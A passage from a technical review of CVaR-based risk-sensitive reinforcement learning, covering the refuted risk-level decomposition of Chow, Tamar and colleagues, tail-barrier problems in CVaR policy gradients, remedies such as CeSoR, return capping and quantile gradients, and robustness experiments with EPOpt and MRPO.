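This method makes the planning problem larger because the remaining target is a continuous number whose range grows with the size of the rewards and the length of the episode. Hau and colleagues note that many researchers have considered the method inefficient for this reason. The search over z can also stop too early. In the example, the best score is 20 for every z from 20 to 40, then rises to 30 at z = 60. A search that stopped on the first plateau would return the policy that always takes the safe action.

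Instead of using a table, a neural network could take the remaining target as an extra input, but the real robot would then have to measure its own rewards while it runs. The robot can also behave oddly, because if later rewards cannot be negative, then once the running return has passed z, every action is equally good for CVaR, including one that makes the robot fall.

### Adding the risk level instead

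Chow, Tamar and colleagues wanted an extra number with a fixed range, so they added the current risk level, which always lies between 0 and 1. They started from a theorem by Pflug and Pichler about a fixed policy. In terms of returns, and leaving out the immediate reward,

CVaR at level y from s = min over ξ of Σ p(s′) ξ(s′) × (CVaR at level yξ(s′) from s′).

Here p(s′) is the probability of the next state under the policy's action. An adversary chooses the factors ξ(s′), which lie between 0 and 1/y and average to one. It can multiply the probability of any whole episode by at most 1/y. If it multiplies the probability of moving to s′ by ξ(s′), it can multiply the probability of the rest of the episode by at most 1/(yξ(s′)), which corresponds to a risk level of yξ(s′).

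In the earlier example of a rare disaster, an episode entered state A or B with equal probability. A always cost 2, and B cost 10 with probability 0.1. At level 0.5, the adversary multiplies the probability of B by 0.2 and that of A by 1.8. The same factors multiply the level, which becomes 0.1 in B, where CVaR is 10, and 0.9 in A, where it is 2. Averaging these under the adversary's probabilities gives 0.5 × 0.2 × 10 + 0.5 × 1.8 × 2 = 2.8, the correct static CVaR.

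To choose actions as well, Chow, Tamar and colleagues put a maximum in front:

V(s, y) = max over a of { r(s, a) + γ · min over ξ of Σ p(s′ | s, a) ξ(s′) V(s′, yξ(s′)) }.

Repeating this update makes the values converge, as with the robust Bellman equation. To run the policy, the program starts with the level y at α, takes the best action for the current state and level, and multiplies the level by ξ(s′) when the robot arrives in s′. Chow, Tamar and colleagues claimed that this method gives the optimal policy for every starting state and risk level in a single computation.

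Since y is continuous, the program stores values only at certain levels and interpolates between them. It interpolates y × V rather than V because, for a discrete return, y × CVaR is piecewise linear in y. For the ten equally likely returns from earlier, whose two lowest are 10 and 20, CVaR is 10 at level 0.1 and 15 at level 0.2. At 0.15, interpolating CVaR itself gives 12.5, which is too low. Interpolating y × CVaR, which is 1 at level 0.1 and 3 at level 0.2, gives 2, and dividing by 0.15 gives the correct CVaR of 13.3. The function y × CVaR is also convex in y, so the search for the worst ξ becomes a linear program.

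Straight lines between points on a convex curve lie on or above it, so interpolation can only overestimate returns or underestimate costs. The estimate used by Chow, Tamar and colleagues is therefore optimistic, as the sign of their error bound shows, although they call it conservative. The error shrinks to zero as the stored levels become denser.

### Displaced obstacles on a grid

Chow, Tamar and colleagues tested the method on a map of 64 by 53 cells with 80 obstacles. A vehicle moves to a neighbouring cell at each step, but with probability 0.05 it slips to a random neighbour instead. It is penalised 1 for each move and 40 for hitting an obstacle, which also ends the run. The discount factor was 0.95, and the program stored 21 risk levels per cell. Computation took about two hours.

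They planned one policy for the mean cost and another for CVaR at α = 0.11, both on the original map. They then made 20 altered maps by moving each obstacle to a neighbouring cell with probability 0.5, and ran each policy 20 times on every map.

| Policy | Failed runs out of 400 | Average cost of successful runs |
|---|---|---|
| Mean cost | over 120 | 18.137 |
| CVaR, α = 0.11 | 5 | 18.878 |

The failure rate fell from over 30 per cent to about 1 per cent, while the average discounted cost rose by only 4 per cent. However, discounting understates the detour, since even an endless journey would have a discounted cost of only 20. The two averages correspond to about 46 and 56 moves, so the cautious route was roughly a fifth longer.

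The robustness guarantee of static CVaR does not cover the displaced obstacles. It covers only reweightings of outcomes that are possible on the original map, where a move into an empty cell never causes a collision. The CVaR policy probably did well because it kept its distance from obstacles to guard against slips, which also helped when the obstacles moved. The result is good evidence that the policy was safer than the one planned for the mean, but it cannot show that the policy was optimal for CVaR.

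### The exchange that fails

Hau and colleagues showed in 2023 that the optimality claim is false, however densely the program stores the risk levels. The correct problem fixes a policy first and then finds the worst reweighting for it:

max over policies of min over ξ.

The value iteration stores, for every next state and level, the value of the best action at that level. It therefore solves

min over ξ of max over actions in each next state.

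In the second problem, the action can depend on the adversary's choice of ξ. A real policy cannot respond this way, because static CVaR takes the worst reweighting of the returns the policy produces. The second problem's value is never lower than the first's, and the proof by Chow, Tamar and colleagues assumed the two were equal.

In the counterexample, α is 0.5 and an episode starts in state s₁ or s₂ with equal probability. State s₂ always returns 10. In s₁, action a₁ returns −50 with probability 0.4 and 100 with probability 0.6, and action a₂ always returns 0.

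With a₁, the worst half of episodes includes all the returns of −50, which have probability 0.2, and returns of 10 make up the remaining 0.3. CVaR is therefore (0.2 × (−50) + 0.3 × 10)/0.5 = −14. With a₂, the worst half consists of the episodes that start in s₁, so CVaR is 0. Choosing between the two actions at random cannot do better, so the best CVaR is 0.

Let ζ be the probability that the adversary assigns to s₁. At α = 0.5, the adversary can choose any ζ from 0 to 1, and the risk level in s₁ is then also ζ. The table gives the reweighted return for each action.

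| ζ | With a₁ | With a₂ | Larger of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.4 | **−14** | 6 | 6 |
| 0.6 | 4 | 4 | **4** |
| 0.8 | 22 | 2 | 22 |
| 1 | 40 | **0** | 40 |

The lowest value in each column is in bold. If the robot fixes its action first, its worst case is −14 or 0, so the best achievable value is 0. The value iteration takes the larger entry in each row and then the lowest of those, which gives 4. In effect, this lets the robot play a₂ if the adversary chooses ζ = 0.4 and switch to a₁ if it chooses ζ = 1.

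Here the error affects the reported value, but it can also lead to the wrong policy. In a second example by Hau and colleagues, s₂ always returns 200 and s₁ offers three actions. Action a₂ returns 0, a₃ returns −100 or 400 with equal probability, and a₁ is a gamble with higher stakes. At α = 0.5, a₃ is best, with a CVaR of 50. But within s₁ alone, a₂ has the highest CVaR at levels below 0.5 and a₁ has the highest at levels above 0.5, so the value iteration never selects a₃. It reports a CVaR of 100 and returns a policy whose true CVaR is 0. Hau and colleagues show that such losses can be arbitrarily large and occur at any α strictly between 0 and 1.

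### What survives the refutation

Pflug and Pichler's decomposition still holds for a fixed policy that does not depend on the risk level, and Hau and colleagues give a new proof of it. Proposition 1 of the 2015 paper, which links static CVaR to errors in the transition probabilities, also concerns a fixed policy and does not rely on the faulty exchange. The faulty exchange also does not affect methods that add the running return to the state, or policy-gradient methods such as EPOpt, which sort whole episodes and never split CVaR into steps.

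A similar decomposition also works for VaR, even when the program chooses the actions. Let ζ(s) be the probability of falling below the target that the planner allows in state s. Then

VaR at level α equals the maximum, over all ζ with Σ p(s) ζ(s) ≤ α, of the lowest VaR at level ζ(s) among the states s.

For VaR, the planner rather than an adversary divides the allowance for failure among the states. Choosing the policy and choosing the allowances are both maximisations, so they can be done in either order. In the first counterexample at α = 0.4, an allowance of 0.4 in each state is enough. It covers the chance of −50 under a₁, so the target can be 100 in s₁ and 10 in s₂. The best VaR is therefore 10, and the policy takes the gamble because the size of the loss does not affect VaR.

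Other work inherited the error before 2023. Hau and colleagues name Stanko and Macek's faster version of the algorithm, Chapman and colleagues' safety analysis, work by Ding and Feinberg, and Jin and colleagues' motion planner for automated vehicles. They also name *Risk-Averse Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning*, which extended the decomposition to unknown models without a proof. Chapman and colleagues had already hinted at the problem.

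The decomposition of entropic value at risk (EVaR) that Ni and Lai published in 2022 fails even for a fixed policy. Suppose two equally likely states return 1 and 0. At α = 0.75 the decomposition gives 0.33, which is the CVaR, while the true EVaR is about 0.14. Ni and Lai gave each state its own limit, which is correct for CVaR, but EVaR limits the Kullback–Leibler divergence only on average over the states. Hau and colleagues give a correct formula for evaluating a fixed policy, but using it to choose actions fails for the same reason as with CVaR.

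### Why one policy cannot serve every risk level

In *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions*, Godbout and Durand (2025) traced the failure to how the value iteration evaluates its own policies. They proved that the value it assigns to a policy that depends on the risk level is never below the policy's true CVaR, and found the exact condition under which the two are equal.

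Their explanation uses the second example. At α = 0.5, value iteration returns the policy "a₁ if the level in s₁ is above 0.5, otherwise a₂". The worst ξ it finds is 1 for both states, so the level stays at 0.5, the robot plays a₂, and the value is the average of 0 and 200, which is 100. But if the robot always plays a₂, the worst half of episodes is all the episodes that start in s₁. Giving them their weight of 2 would raise the level in s₁ to 0.5 × 2 = 1, where the policy prescribes a₁. The evaluation therefore misses this reweighting, because it calculates the value as if the reweighting would change the robot's action. When the policy runs, the level is always 0.5 and the robot never switches.

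The value is correct only if the program can assign a risk level to every partial episode so that three conditions all hold. The final levels must match the worst-case weights on whole episodes, the levels must average correctly from each step to the next, and the policy must prescribe the actions the robot took. A policy that ignores the risk level always meets the third condition, which is why evaluation works for such policies.

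Some policies that depend on the level also pass the test. One of them plays a₃ in s₁ at levels of 0.5 or more and a₂ below that. Its computed value equals its true CVaR of 50, which is the best possible CVaR. Value iteration could therefore represent an optimal policy in this example, but it selects the policy whose value is inflated to 100.

Godbout and Durand then used the same example to show that no deterministic policy based on state and risk level can be optimal for every starting α.

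| Starting α | Best action in s₁ | Worst-case factor ξ for s₁ | Level on arrival in s₁ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | a₂ | 2 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | a₃ | 1 | 0.5 |
| 0.75 | a₁ | 2/3 | 0.5 |

The policy would have to take three different actions in the same state at the same level. So as long as the policy depends only on the state and the level, no algorithm can provide the main attraction of the 2015 method, a single computation for all risk levels.

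Godbout and Durand recommend planning for one chosen risk level, as they say the running-return method does. But that method can use one table for every risk level, because the shortfall table W(s, y) does not depend on α. Once the table has been computed for all remaining targets, only the starting target z changes with the risk level.

For methods that use the risk level, Godbout and Durand leave open whether a correctly evaluated version of the best policy always exists at a given α. They also leave open how to detect an inflated value without finding the worst-case weights on whole episodes. An engineer who already has a policy can run it many times in the simulator and compare the CVaR of the returns with the computed value. In the second example, the simulated CVaR would be about 0 and the computed value 100, which would expose the error but not show that a₃ was the better action.

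## How training on the worst episodes fails, and the remedies

Policy-gradient methods such as EPOpt avoid the faulty exchange, but they simulate many episodes and learn from only a few. This makes the gradient noisy, can reduce it to exactly zero, and can keep the policy from learning good strategies that have already appeared in the simulated episodes.

### Wasted episodes

With 240 episodes per update and α = 0.1, EPOpt trains on the 24 worst. If those episodes are about as noisy as the others, an average over 24 has ten times the variance of an average over 240. To match the precision of ordinary training on all 240, EPOpt would have to simulate 2,400 episodes per update, or 24,000 at α = 0.01.

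Making bad episodes more common reduces the waste. Tamar and colleagues did this by distorting the simulator's transitions. *Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning* instead changes the conditions of an episode, such as the hour at which a self-driving car collects data. It uses the cross-entropy method, which gradually fits a distribution of conditions to those that produce the worst returns. Each iteration works as follows:

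1. Draw a fifth of the episodes from the original distribution of conditions and the rest from a harder one.
2. Run the policy in all of them, and estimate VaR from the first group only.
3. Weight each episode in the second group by the original probability of its conditions divided by their probability under the harder distribution.
4. Refit the harder distribution to the conditions of the lowest-return episodes, using these weights.
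5. Update the policy with the weighted CVaR gradient.

If the condition is a normally distributed quantity such as torso mass, step 4 only requires a weighted mean and variance. The episodes drawn from the original distribution matter because the hardest conditions change as the policy improves, and a sampler that had stopped visiting some conditions would have no data showing that they had become harder.

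To use the method, the user must be able to set the environment's conditions and know their probabilities. EPOpt's simulators allow this, but a fixed dataset does not. The user also has to choose a family of distributions for the sampler. If no distribution in the family resembles the worst conditions, the sampler eliminates only part of the waste.

### When the worst episodes all score the same

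The CVaR gradient weights each tail episode by its return minus VaR. If more than a fraction α of episodes share the lowest return, VaR equals that return and every weight is zero. Using the tail mean as the baseline does not help, because the tail mean also equals the lowest return.

*Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning* calls this a tail barrier. A policy has a β-tail barrier if all quantiles of its return up to level β are equal. When β exceeds α, a small change in the policy cannot change CVaR, because any episode that leaves the tail is replaced by another with the same return. Tamar and colleagues' theorem rules this out by assuming continuous returns, but barriers are common in tasks where every failed attempt has the same return.

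In the guarded maze, for example, an agent earns 16 points for reaching a target and loses 1 point per step, for at most 32 steps. The short route crosses a zone where, in 20 per cent of episodes, a guard imposes an exponentially distributed penalty with a mean of 32. Over all episodes the penalty averages 6.4 points, less than the agent loses through the extra steps of the long route, so the short route has the better mean. At α = 0.05, however, the tail of the short route consists of the worst quarter of the episodes with a guard, in which the penalty averages about 76, so the long route has the better CVaR. An agent that reaches neither the guard nor the target always scores −32.

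Trained on the CVaR gradient, the agent soon learned to avoid the guard. After about ten updates, every episode in the worst 5 per cent scored −32 in most batches. In the thirtieth batch, about 90 per cent of all episodes scored −32.

The agent could still escape by luck, if a batch contained so few barrier episodes that the estimated VaR landed above the barrier. With N = 400 episodes, α = 0.05 and β = 0.25, about 100 episodes should fall in the barrier, and an escape requires fewer than 20. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on how far a sample average strays from its mean, limits the probability of this to exp(−2N(β − α)²). Without an escape the gradient is zero, so the policy stays the same and the next batch has the same odds. Over n batches, therefore,

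P(escape) ≤ n · exp(−2N(β − α)²).

For a million batches this is 10⁶ × e⁻³², or about 1.3 × 10⁻⁸. Larger batches make the problem worse because they estimate the quantile more accurately. The bound is uninformative for narrow barriers. With EPOpt's 240 episodes, α = 0.1 and β = 0.2, it is 0.8 per cent per batch, which adds up to more than 100 per cent over 200 batches.

### Capping the good returns

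Mead, Costen and colleagues (2025), in *Return Capping*, keep every episode but cut any return above a cap C down to C:

maximise E[min(R, C)].

Maximising the average of min(R, C) minimises the average shortfall below C, because min(R, C) = C − (C − R)⁺. If C is the VaR of the best policy, meaning the one with the highest CVaR, then minimising this shortfall also maximises CVaR. Setting z = C in the maximum formula for CVaR gives a lower bound on every policy's CVaR and the exact CVaR of the best policy. The policy with the smallest average shortfall has the highest lower bound, which is at least the best policy's CVaR, so its own CVaR must also be the best possible.

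Capping the ten equally likely returns from earlier at 30 leaves one return of 10, one of 20 and eight of 30, with a mean of 27. Because every episode now counts, any constant baseline is valid. Subtracting 27 gives weights of −17 and −7 for the two worst episodes and +3 for each of the others.

Capping returns at the current VaR doesn't remove a tail barrier. The expected gradient is only α times the usual CVaR gradient, and in a barrier all the capped returns are equal. Mead and colleagues therefore set a minimum cap. If the barrier is at −32 and the minimum cap is −30, an episode that reaches the target counts as −30, and the policy can learn that this is better than −32.

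Nobody knows the best policy's VaR in advance, so the program moves the cap towards the current VaR after each batch:

C ← max( C + η(VaR − C), minimum cap ),

where η is a step size. The minimum must not exceed the best policy's VaR. The CVaR of any policy satisfies this condition, and Mead and colleagues usually set the minimum slightly above the CVaR of a policy that does nothing. They also apply the cap step by step, so that a reward counts only until the running return reaches the cap. With a cap of 30, rewards of 20, 20 and 5 become 20, 10 and 0. The policy receives the running return as an extra input, which the best policy for static CVaR may need.

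Mead and colleagues tested return capping on a version of the guarded maze in which the step penalty never stops, so staying put for all 161 steps scores worse than taking the short route, even by CVaR. At α = 0.05, return capping found the long route in all six training runs. A version of the CVaR gradient built on the standard algorithm PPO found it in two of six, and the original gradient never reached the target. In a road-navigation task, the PPO version learned about as well as return capping in six of eight runs but never reached the destination in the other two. Mead and colleagues left those two runs out of their main plot and showed them in an appendix.

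The results of return capping depend heavily on the minimum cap. In both mazes tested, setting it to the best policy's VaR made the agent settle on the short route. A low minimum worked better, because at first it made all routes to the target about equally good and gave the agent time to find the long one. But a low minimum did not work reliably in a lunar-lander task, so that experiment used the CVaR of an ordinary policy, which took 400,000 simulation steps to train. Return capping is therefore most useful when a suitable minimum is easy to find, and there is no general rule for finding one.

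### Successes that never reach the update

In the original guarded maze, about 10 per cent of the agent's early episodes reached the target by the long route, and by about the fifteenth batch up to half did. None of these episodes was among the worst 5 per cent, so the update never included them. *Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning* calls this "blindness to success".

Its remedy is CeSoR, short for Cross-entropy Soft-Risk, which combines the cross-entropy sampler with a gradually falling risk level. At iteration m of M, the policy update uses

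α′ = max( α, 1 − (1 − α) · m/(0.8M) ).

In the maze, with M = 250 and α = 0.05, α′ is 0.525 at iteration 100 and reaches 0.05 at iteration 200. Early updates therefore include most of the successful episodes.

| Training in the guarded maze | Behaviour learned | Mean return | CVaR, α = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary policy gradient | short route | **4** | −63 |
| CVaR gradient | avoids the guard, never reaches the target | −32 | −32 |
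| CeSoR | long route | 2 | **−7** |

Both parts of CeSoR were necessary. The agent still missed the long route when trained with the sampler alone. With only the falling risk level, it learned the short route and had stopped trying the long one by the time α′ was low enough to penalise the tolls.

The paper's explanation is that the sampler keeps the agent cautious while α′ is high. This is incomplete, because exact importance weights would cancel the extra hazards on average, and the sampler would only make the gradient less noisy. However, the program restricts the weights to between 1/5 and 5. The correct weight for an episode with a very high toll can be below 1/5, so the restriction may give such episodes too much influence and make the agent more cautious.

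EPOpt's warm start also begins at α = 1, but it switches to the final α in one jump. In the maze, starting from an ordinary policy only encouraged the short route, and the gradual schedule without the sampler did no better. The warm start probably works for the hopper because a robust way of hopping is close to an ordinary one, but in the maze the cautious strategy is a different route from the short one.

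CeSoR also did well on two larger problems, both at α = 0.01. In one, a driving game, a car follows an erratic leader for 30 seconds, and the leader brakes hard in about 4 per cent of episodes. CeSoR reduced the CVaR of the cost by 28 per cent relative to the other methods, kept a safer distance, and avoided the collisions that the ordinary policy occasionally had. The plain CVaR gradient did worse than ordinary training even on CVaR.

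The other problem was allocating computer servers, where demand peaked suddenly in about one of every 72 one-hour episodes. The policy trained with the plain CVaR gradient kept eight servers running all the time, while CeSoR's policy normally used five and added more during peaks. CeSoR's CVaR cost was 17 per cent lower than the plain CVaR gradient's and 44 per cent lower than ordinary training's, while its average cost was only 7 per cent higher than ordinary training's. These results are encouraging, but the paper shows how returns vary between test episodes, not between training runs with different random seeds.

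### Mixing in an ordinary policy

CeSoR can't be used when the conditions are outside the user's control. Luo, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *A Simple Mixture Policy Parameterization for Improving Sample Efficiency of CVaR Optimization*, avoid this requirement by building the policy from two parts:

π(a | s) = w(s) π′(a | s) + (1 − w(s)) πₙ(a | s).

Here πₙ is an ordinary policy trained for the mean return, π′ is an adjustable policy, and w(s) is the probability of using π′ in state s. The CVaR gradient trains only π′ and w. An offline algorithm, which learns from stored data, trains πₙ on all the episodes collected so far, so none are wasted. The ordinary policy also produces enough successful episodes to break up a tail barrier.

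This works best when the cautious policy differs from the ordinary one in only a few states. In Luo and colleagues' version of the guarded maze, the two differ mainly in the first move, and after training w was high near the start and low elsewhere. The researchers gave the program the best ordinary policy in advance, which made this test easier.

They also tested the half-cheetah and a four-legged robot called the ant. Both robots earned rewards for moving away from the start in either direction, but the rewards on one side had heavy noise added. With α = 0.2 and 15 episodes per update, the plain CVaR gradient learned from only three of those episodes, and both robots stayed near the start. With the mixture, they moved away from the noisy side. In the driving game, CeSoR did slightly better than the mixture, but it had the advantage of controlling the leader's behaviour.

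The mixture can fail if the cautious and ordinary policies conflict. In Mead and colleagues' lunar-lander task, landing on the right adds a random bonus with a mean of 70 and a standard deviation of 100. If nothing else varies, landing there raises the mean return by 70 but lowers CVaR at α = 0.2 by about 70. The mixture learned the ordinary policy, which lands on the right.

### Quantile gradients

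CVaR at level α is the average of the VaRs at all levels from 0 to α. Luo and Delage (2026), in *Boosting CVaR Policy Optimization with Quantile Gradients*, use this to write the same objective in two ways:

maximise (1 − ω) · CVaR at level α + ω · average of VaR at level β, for β between 0 and α.

The two terms are equal, so the weight ω does not change the goal, but it lets the program combine two estimates of the gradient. The first term uses the usual CVaR gradient. Because VaR, unlike CVaR, can be optimised step by step, the second term lets the program learn from every transition.

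A value network estimates v(s, β), the β-quantile of the return still to come from state s. After a reward r and a move to s′, the program draws a random level u between 0 and 1 and applies the update

v(s, β) ← v(s, β) + η( β − 1[ r + γv(s′, u) < v(s, β) ] ),

where 1[…] is 1 if the inequality holds and 0 otherwise. At β = 0.1, the estimate rises by 0.1η after an outcome at least as good as expected and falls by 0.9η after a worse one. The two effects balance when 10 per cent of outcomes are worse, which is the definition of the 0.1-quantile.

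In the simplest version, the term in the outer brackets also weights the action's score. A good outcome makes the action slightly more likely, and a bad one makes it much less likely, so successful episodes affect the policy too. Each episode starts with a random β between 0 and α. At every later state, the program sets β to the lowest level at which the estimated quantile reaches the return still needed.

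Luo and Delage tested the method with ten random seeds and only 20 episodes per update, so at α = 0.1 the plain CVaR gradient used just two episodes per update. In a version of the guarded maze, the quantile method quickly and reliably learned the long route, while return capping did so only in some runs. The comparison probably understates how well return capping can perform, because Luo and Delage set its cap at the best policy's VaR, which had worked badly in Mead and colleagues' mazes. Another method, by Kim and Min (2024), weights each reward by a learned probability that the episode will end in the tail. It failed in the maze and on the lunar lander, perhaps because this probability is hard to learn.

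On the lunar lander at α = 0.2, only the quantile method came close to landing on the quiet side every time. It also balanced a pendulum while avoiding a region with noisy rewards. Luo and Delage present these results as learning curves rather than tables. In both tasks the noise averaged zero, so avoiding it did not lower the mean return. The tests do not show how well the method works when improving the worst returns lowers the mean.

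The quantile method doesn't need control of the environment or a minimum cap, but it needs good quantile estimates because it uses them to choose β at each step. Luo and Delage have not proved that the VaR part converges from an arbitrary starting policy. They suggest reducing ω to zero during training, which leaves the plain CVaR gradient at the end.

### Learning the whole distribution of returns

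Distributional reinforcement learning also uses a network that estimates many quantiles, but it learns the distribution of the return for each action in each state. The program can then choose the action with the highest CVaR. According to Luo and colleagues, Lim and Malik showed in 2022 that this rule optimises neither static nor nested CVaR.

If the objective is static CVaR, the rule leads to the same mistake as the robot made when it abandoned its original plan. If the objective is nested CVaR, the rule can also give the wrong choice. Suppose α = 0.5 and an agent must choose between a certain loss of 1.75 and two fair coin tosses, each of which adds a loss of 1 on tails. The CVaR of the total loss from the tosses is 1.5, so the rule selects the tosses. Nested CVaR counts each toss as a certain loss of 1, for a total of 2, so the loss of 1.75 is better under that objective.

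Lim and Malik proposed combining the learned distribution with the running-return method instead. According to Luo and colleagues, if the best policy exists and is unique, it is a fixed point of this procedure, but little is known about how the procedure behaves before reaching it. *Is Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Properly Resolved?* (2023), which proposes a rival method, objects that there is no convergence proof. It also objects that the target comes from the learned return distribution, so errors in that distribution can lead to the wrong policy. In Luo and colleagues' lunar lander experiment at α = 0.1, neither the original rule nor the corrected one learned a reasonable policy.

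Distributional methods can also overlook successful strategies. In the guarded maze, a standard distributional algorithm trained for the mean return had a mean of 3 and a CVaR of −73. When it was trained and run with the CVaR rule, its mean and CVaR were both −32, the same as with the plain CVaR gradient.

Keramati, Tamkin and colleagues (2019), in *Being Optimistic to Be Conservative*, encourage exploration by shifting probability from the lower to the upper tail of the learned return distribution, which makes the agent optimistic about what it does not yet know. They report that their method found good CVaR policies substantially faster than earlier methods in several simulated environments. However, Luo and colleagues list it among the methods that choose the action with the highest CVaR at each step, so Lim and Malik's objection also applies to it. More exploration would probably not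 have made the plain CVaR gradient work in the guarded maze, where up to half of the episodes in a batch already took the long route.

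## What experiments show about robustness to changed environments

The remedies for noisy gradients and tail barriers help find a policy with a high CVaR in the training environments. An engineer also needs the policy to work in new environments, but optimising CVaR gives no guarantees for those outside the source distribution. Only experiments can show whether training on the worst episodes works better there than plain domain randomisation.

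### EPOpt against ordinary algorithms

In *Assessing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Packer, Gao and colleagues (2018) tested EPOpt on six simulated tasks: the half-cheetah, the hopper and four classic control problems, such as balancing a pole on a cart. Each task has three versions. The default version keeps the physics fixed. The random version draws two or three parameters uniformly from a range around the default at the start of each episode, and the extreme version draws every parameter from outside that range. For example, the hopper's friction is between 0.5 and 1.1 in the random version, and between 0.2 and 0.5 or between 1.1 and 1.4 in the extreme version.

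Each policy was trained for 15,000 episodes and tested for 1,000. The score is the percentage of test episodes that reach a goal, such as walking 20 metres. The table shows average scores over five runs for the standard algorithm PPO and for EPOpt built on PPO. "Inside" means that training and testing both used the random version. "Outside" is the geometric mean of three success rates, two from training on the default version and testing on the random and extreme versions, and one from training on the random version and testing on the extreme one.

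| Task | PPO, inside | EPOpt, inside | PPO, outside | EPOpt, outside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pole on a cart | 100 | 99.5 | 86.2 | 73.6 |
| Car on a hill | 84.1 | 84.9 | 90.2 | 87.4 |
| Two-link swing-up | 72.8 | 69.2 | 64.9 | 65.1 |
| Pendulum | 31.8 | 77.3 | 0 | 54.7 |
| Half-cheetah | 95.0 | 99.3 | 38.5 | 53.4 |
| Hopper | 39.7 | 80.8 | 10.4 | 21.4 |
| Average | 70.6 | **85.2** | 48.4 | **59.3** |

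EPOpt's average lead outside the range is 11 points, but only about 2 without the pendulum, where PPO failed completely. PPO also scored 0 when it trained and tested on the default pendulum, while EPOpt scored 100. The default version has only one model, so protection against bad models cannot explain that gap. EPOpt learned from batches of 100 whole episodes, whereas PPO used trajectories of 128 to 512 steps, and the search over learning rates included higher values for EPOpt. Either difference could explain PPO's failure.

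The "outside" score is also a poor measure of what an ensemble adds, because two of its three parts come from policies trained on a single model. Only training on the random version and testing on the extreme one addresses the question directly, and the published tables give just the combined figure. (Nor are extreme models always harder. Several algorithms did better outside the range on the hill task, apparently because the extreme version includes many light cars with strong engines.)

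The best evidence for EPOpt comes from the hopper, where the success rate inside the range rose from 40 to 81 per cent. Rajeswaran and colleagues had also found that falls became much rarer. However, the success rate's standard deviation across the five runs was 29 points. On the default hopper, EPOpt's mean success rate was 59 per cent with a standard deviation of 48 points, about what three nearly perfect runs and two complete failures would produce.

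EPOpt mostly failed to learn when it was built on A2C, an actor-critic algorithm. It succeeded in 8 per cent of episodes inside the range, compared with 77 per cent for plain A2C. Packer and colleagues concluded from this result that ordinary algorithms generalise better than specialised ones. But plain A2C updated its policy after every 5 to 15 steps, while the EPOpt version updated only after every 100 episodes and so completed just 150 iterations, which may be too few. Of the feed-forward policies, EPOpt with PPO had the highest average inside the range, and plain A2C had the highest outside it, at 64 per cent.

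Packer and colleagues suggest that EPOpt needs continuous actions, because it helped only on the pendulum, half-cheetah and hopper tasks. Another possible reason is a tail barrier, which arises when the worst episodes all score the same and so give EPOpt no signal for improvement. Every episode scores −200 on the hill-climbing task if it never reaches the top, and every episode scores 200 on the pole-balancing task if it balances to the end.

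### When tail training loses on its own objective

Jiang, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Monotonic Robust Policy Optimization with Model Discrepancy*, object that EPOpt discards all the better episodes and so improves the worst case at the expense of the average. Their alternative, MRPO, also trains on some of the good episodes. In each iteration it draws 100 models, runs one episode in each, and gives every model the score

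return − κ × (distance between its parameters and those of the worst model).

It then trains on the episodes from models that score at least as high as the worst one. Suppose a hopper does worst at a torso mass of 9, with a return of 20, and κ is 10. A model with mass 8 and return 35 scores 25, so it stays in the batch because it resembles the worst model. A model with mass 3 and return 90 scores 30 and stays because its return is high. A model with mass 4 and return 60 scores 10 and is excluded. In the experiments, Jiang and colleagues used the worst tenth of models as the reference instead of the single worst model.

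The method comes from a lower bound on the return in the worst model after a policy update. The bound is the average return over the sampled models minus two penalties. One grows with how much the worst model's transitions differ from those of the other models, and the other grows with how much the policy changes. A high average therefore implies a good worst case if the models are similar enough.

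The evidence for MRPO is experimental, because in practice the bound is too loose to guarantee anything. Its penalty for differences between models is their total variation distance multiplied by 2γ/(1 − γ)² times the largest reward. At γ = 0.99 this factor is 19,800 times the largest reward, while the return can be at most 100 times the largest reward. A distance of just over 0.01 therefore pushes the bound below the lowest possible return. In a deterministic simulator with continuous states, any change in the next state, however small, gives a distance of 1. Jiang and colleagues found that the full penalty would leave very few episodes to train on, so they replaced it with the adjustable κ.

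They compared it with domain randomisation and with their own version of EPOpt at α = 0.1 on six robot tasks adapted from Packer and colleagues' benchmark. The table gives mean returns over the training range, from four random seeds.

| Task | Average: domain randomisation | Average: EPOpt | Average: MRPO | Worst tenth: domain randomisation | Worst tenth: EPOpt | Worst tenth: MRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
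| Walker | **2305** | 1213 | 2065 | 1705 | 1069 | **1878** |
| Hopper | 2250 | 1903 | **2257** | 1254 | 1440 | **2048** |
| Half-cheetah | **2970** | 1810 | 2537 | 1883 | 1279 | **2167** |
| Pendulum on a cart | 907 | 843 | **929** | 239 | 332 | **351** |
| Double pendulum on a cart | 8253 | **9222** | 9185 | 1355 | **5450** | 5137 |
| Pole on a cart | 996 | 895 | **999** | 962 | 791 | **988** |

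On the walker, half-cheetah and pole, EPOpt did worse than domain randomisation even on the worst tenth. The best policy for the worst tenth would score at least as well there as a policy trained for the average, so EPOpt failed to optimise its own objective in these tasks. The results are therefore weak evidence about whether that objective is a good one. Each update used only ten episodes. Jiang and colleagues also describe their version as training purely on the worst episodes, which suggests that it skipped EPOpt's warm start.

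On the double pendulum, EPOpt had the best performance both on average and in the worst tenth, so training on the tail doesn't always lower average performance. MRPO did better than domain randomisation in the worst tenth on all six tasks, but its average was 10 per cent lower on the walker and 15 per cent lower on the half-cheetah. These reductions are larger than Jiang and colleagues' summary implies.

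Jiang and colleagues then tested the policies outside the training range. The hopper, for example, trained with friction between 0.5 and 1.1 and was tested with friction between 0.2 and 0.5 and a lighter body. Colour maps show the results for the walker, hopper, half-cheetah and single pendulum, averaged over five runs. All the policies got worse as friction fell or, for the pendulum, as the cart shrank. MRPO worked over the widest range, while domain randomisation and EPOpt transferred poorly. EPOpt showed no visible advantage over domain randomisation in this test, which is the clearest comparison of the two methods outside the training range.

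### Keeping the average and protecting the tail

Another way to protect the average return is to maximise it while keeping CVaR above a floor, as Chow and Ghavamzadeh did for a single environment. *Learning Robust Options by Conditional Value at Risk Optimization* (Hiraoka, Imagawa and colleagues, 2019) extended this to an ensemble of models with a method called OC3, which averages the return over all the models and uses CVaR at α = 0.1. OC3's policies consist of options, which are sub-policies that each run for several steps, such as one for walking and one for jumping.

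The derivation assumes rectangularity. An implementation can avoid this assumption by drawing one model per episode, an option Hiraoka and colleagues mention.

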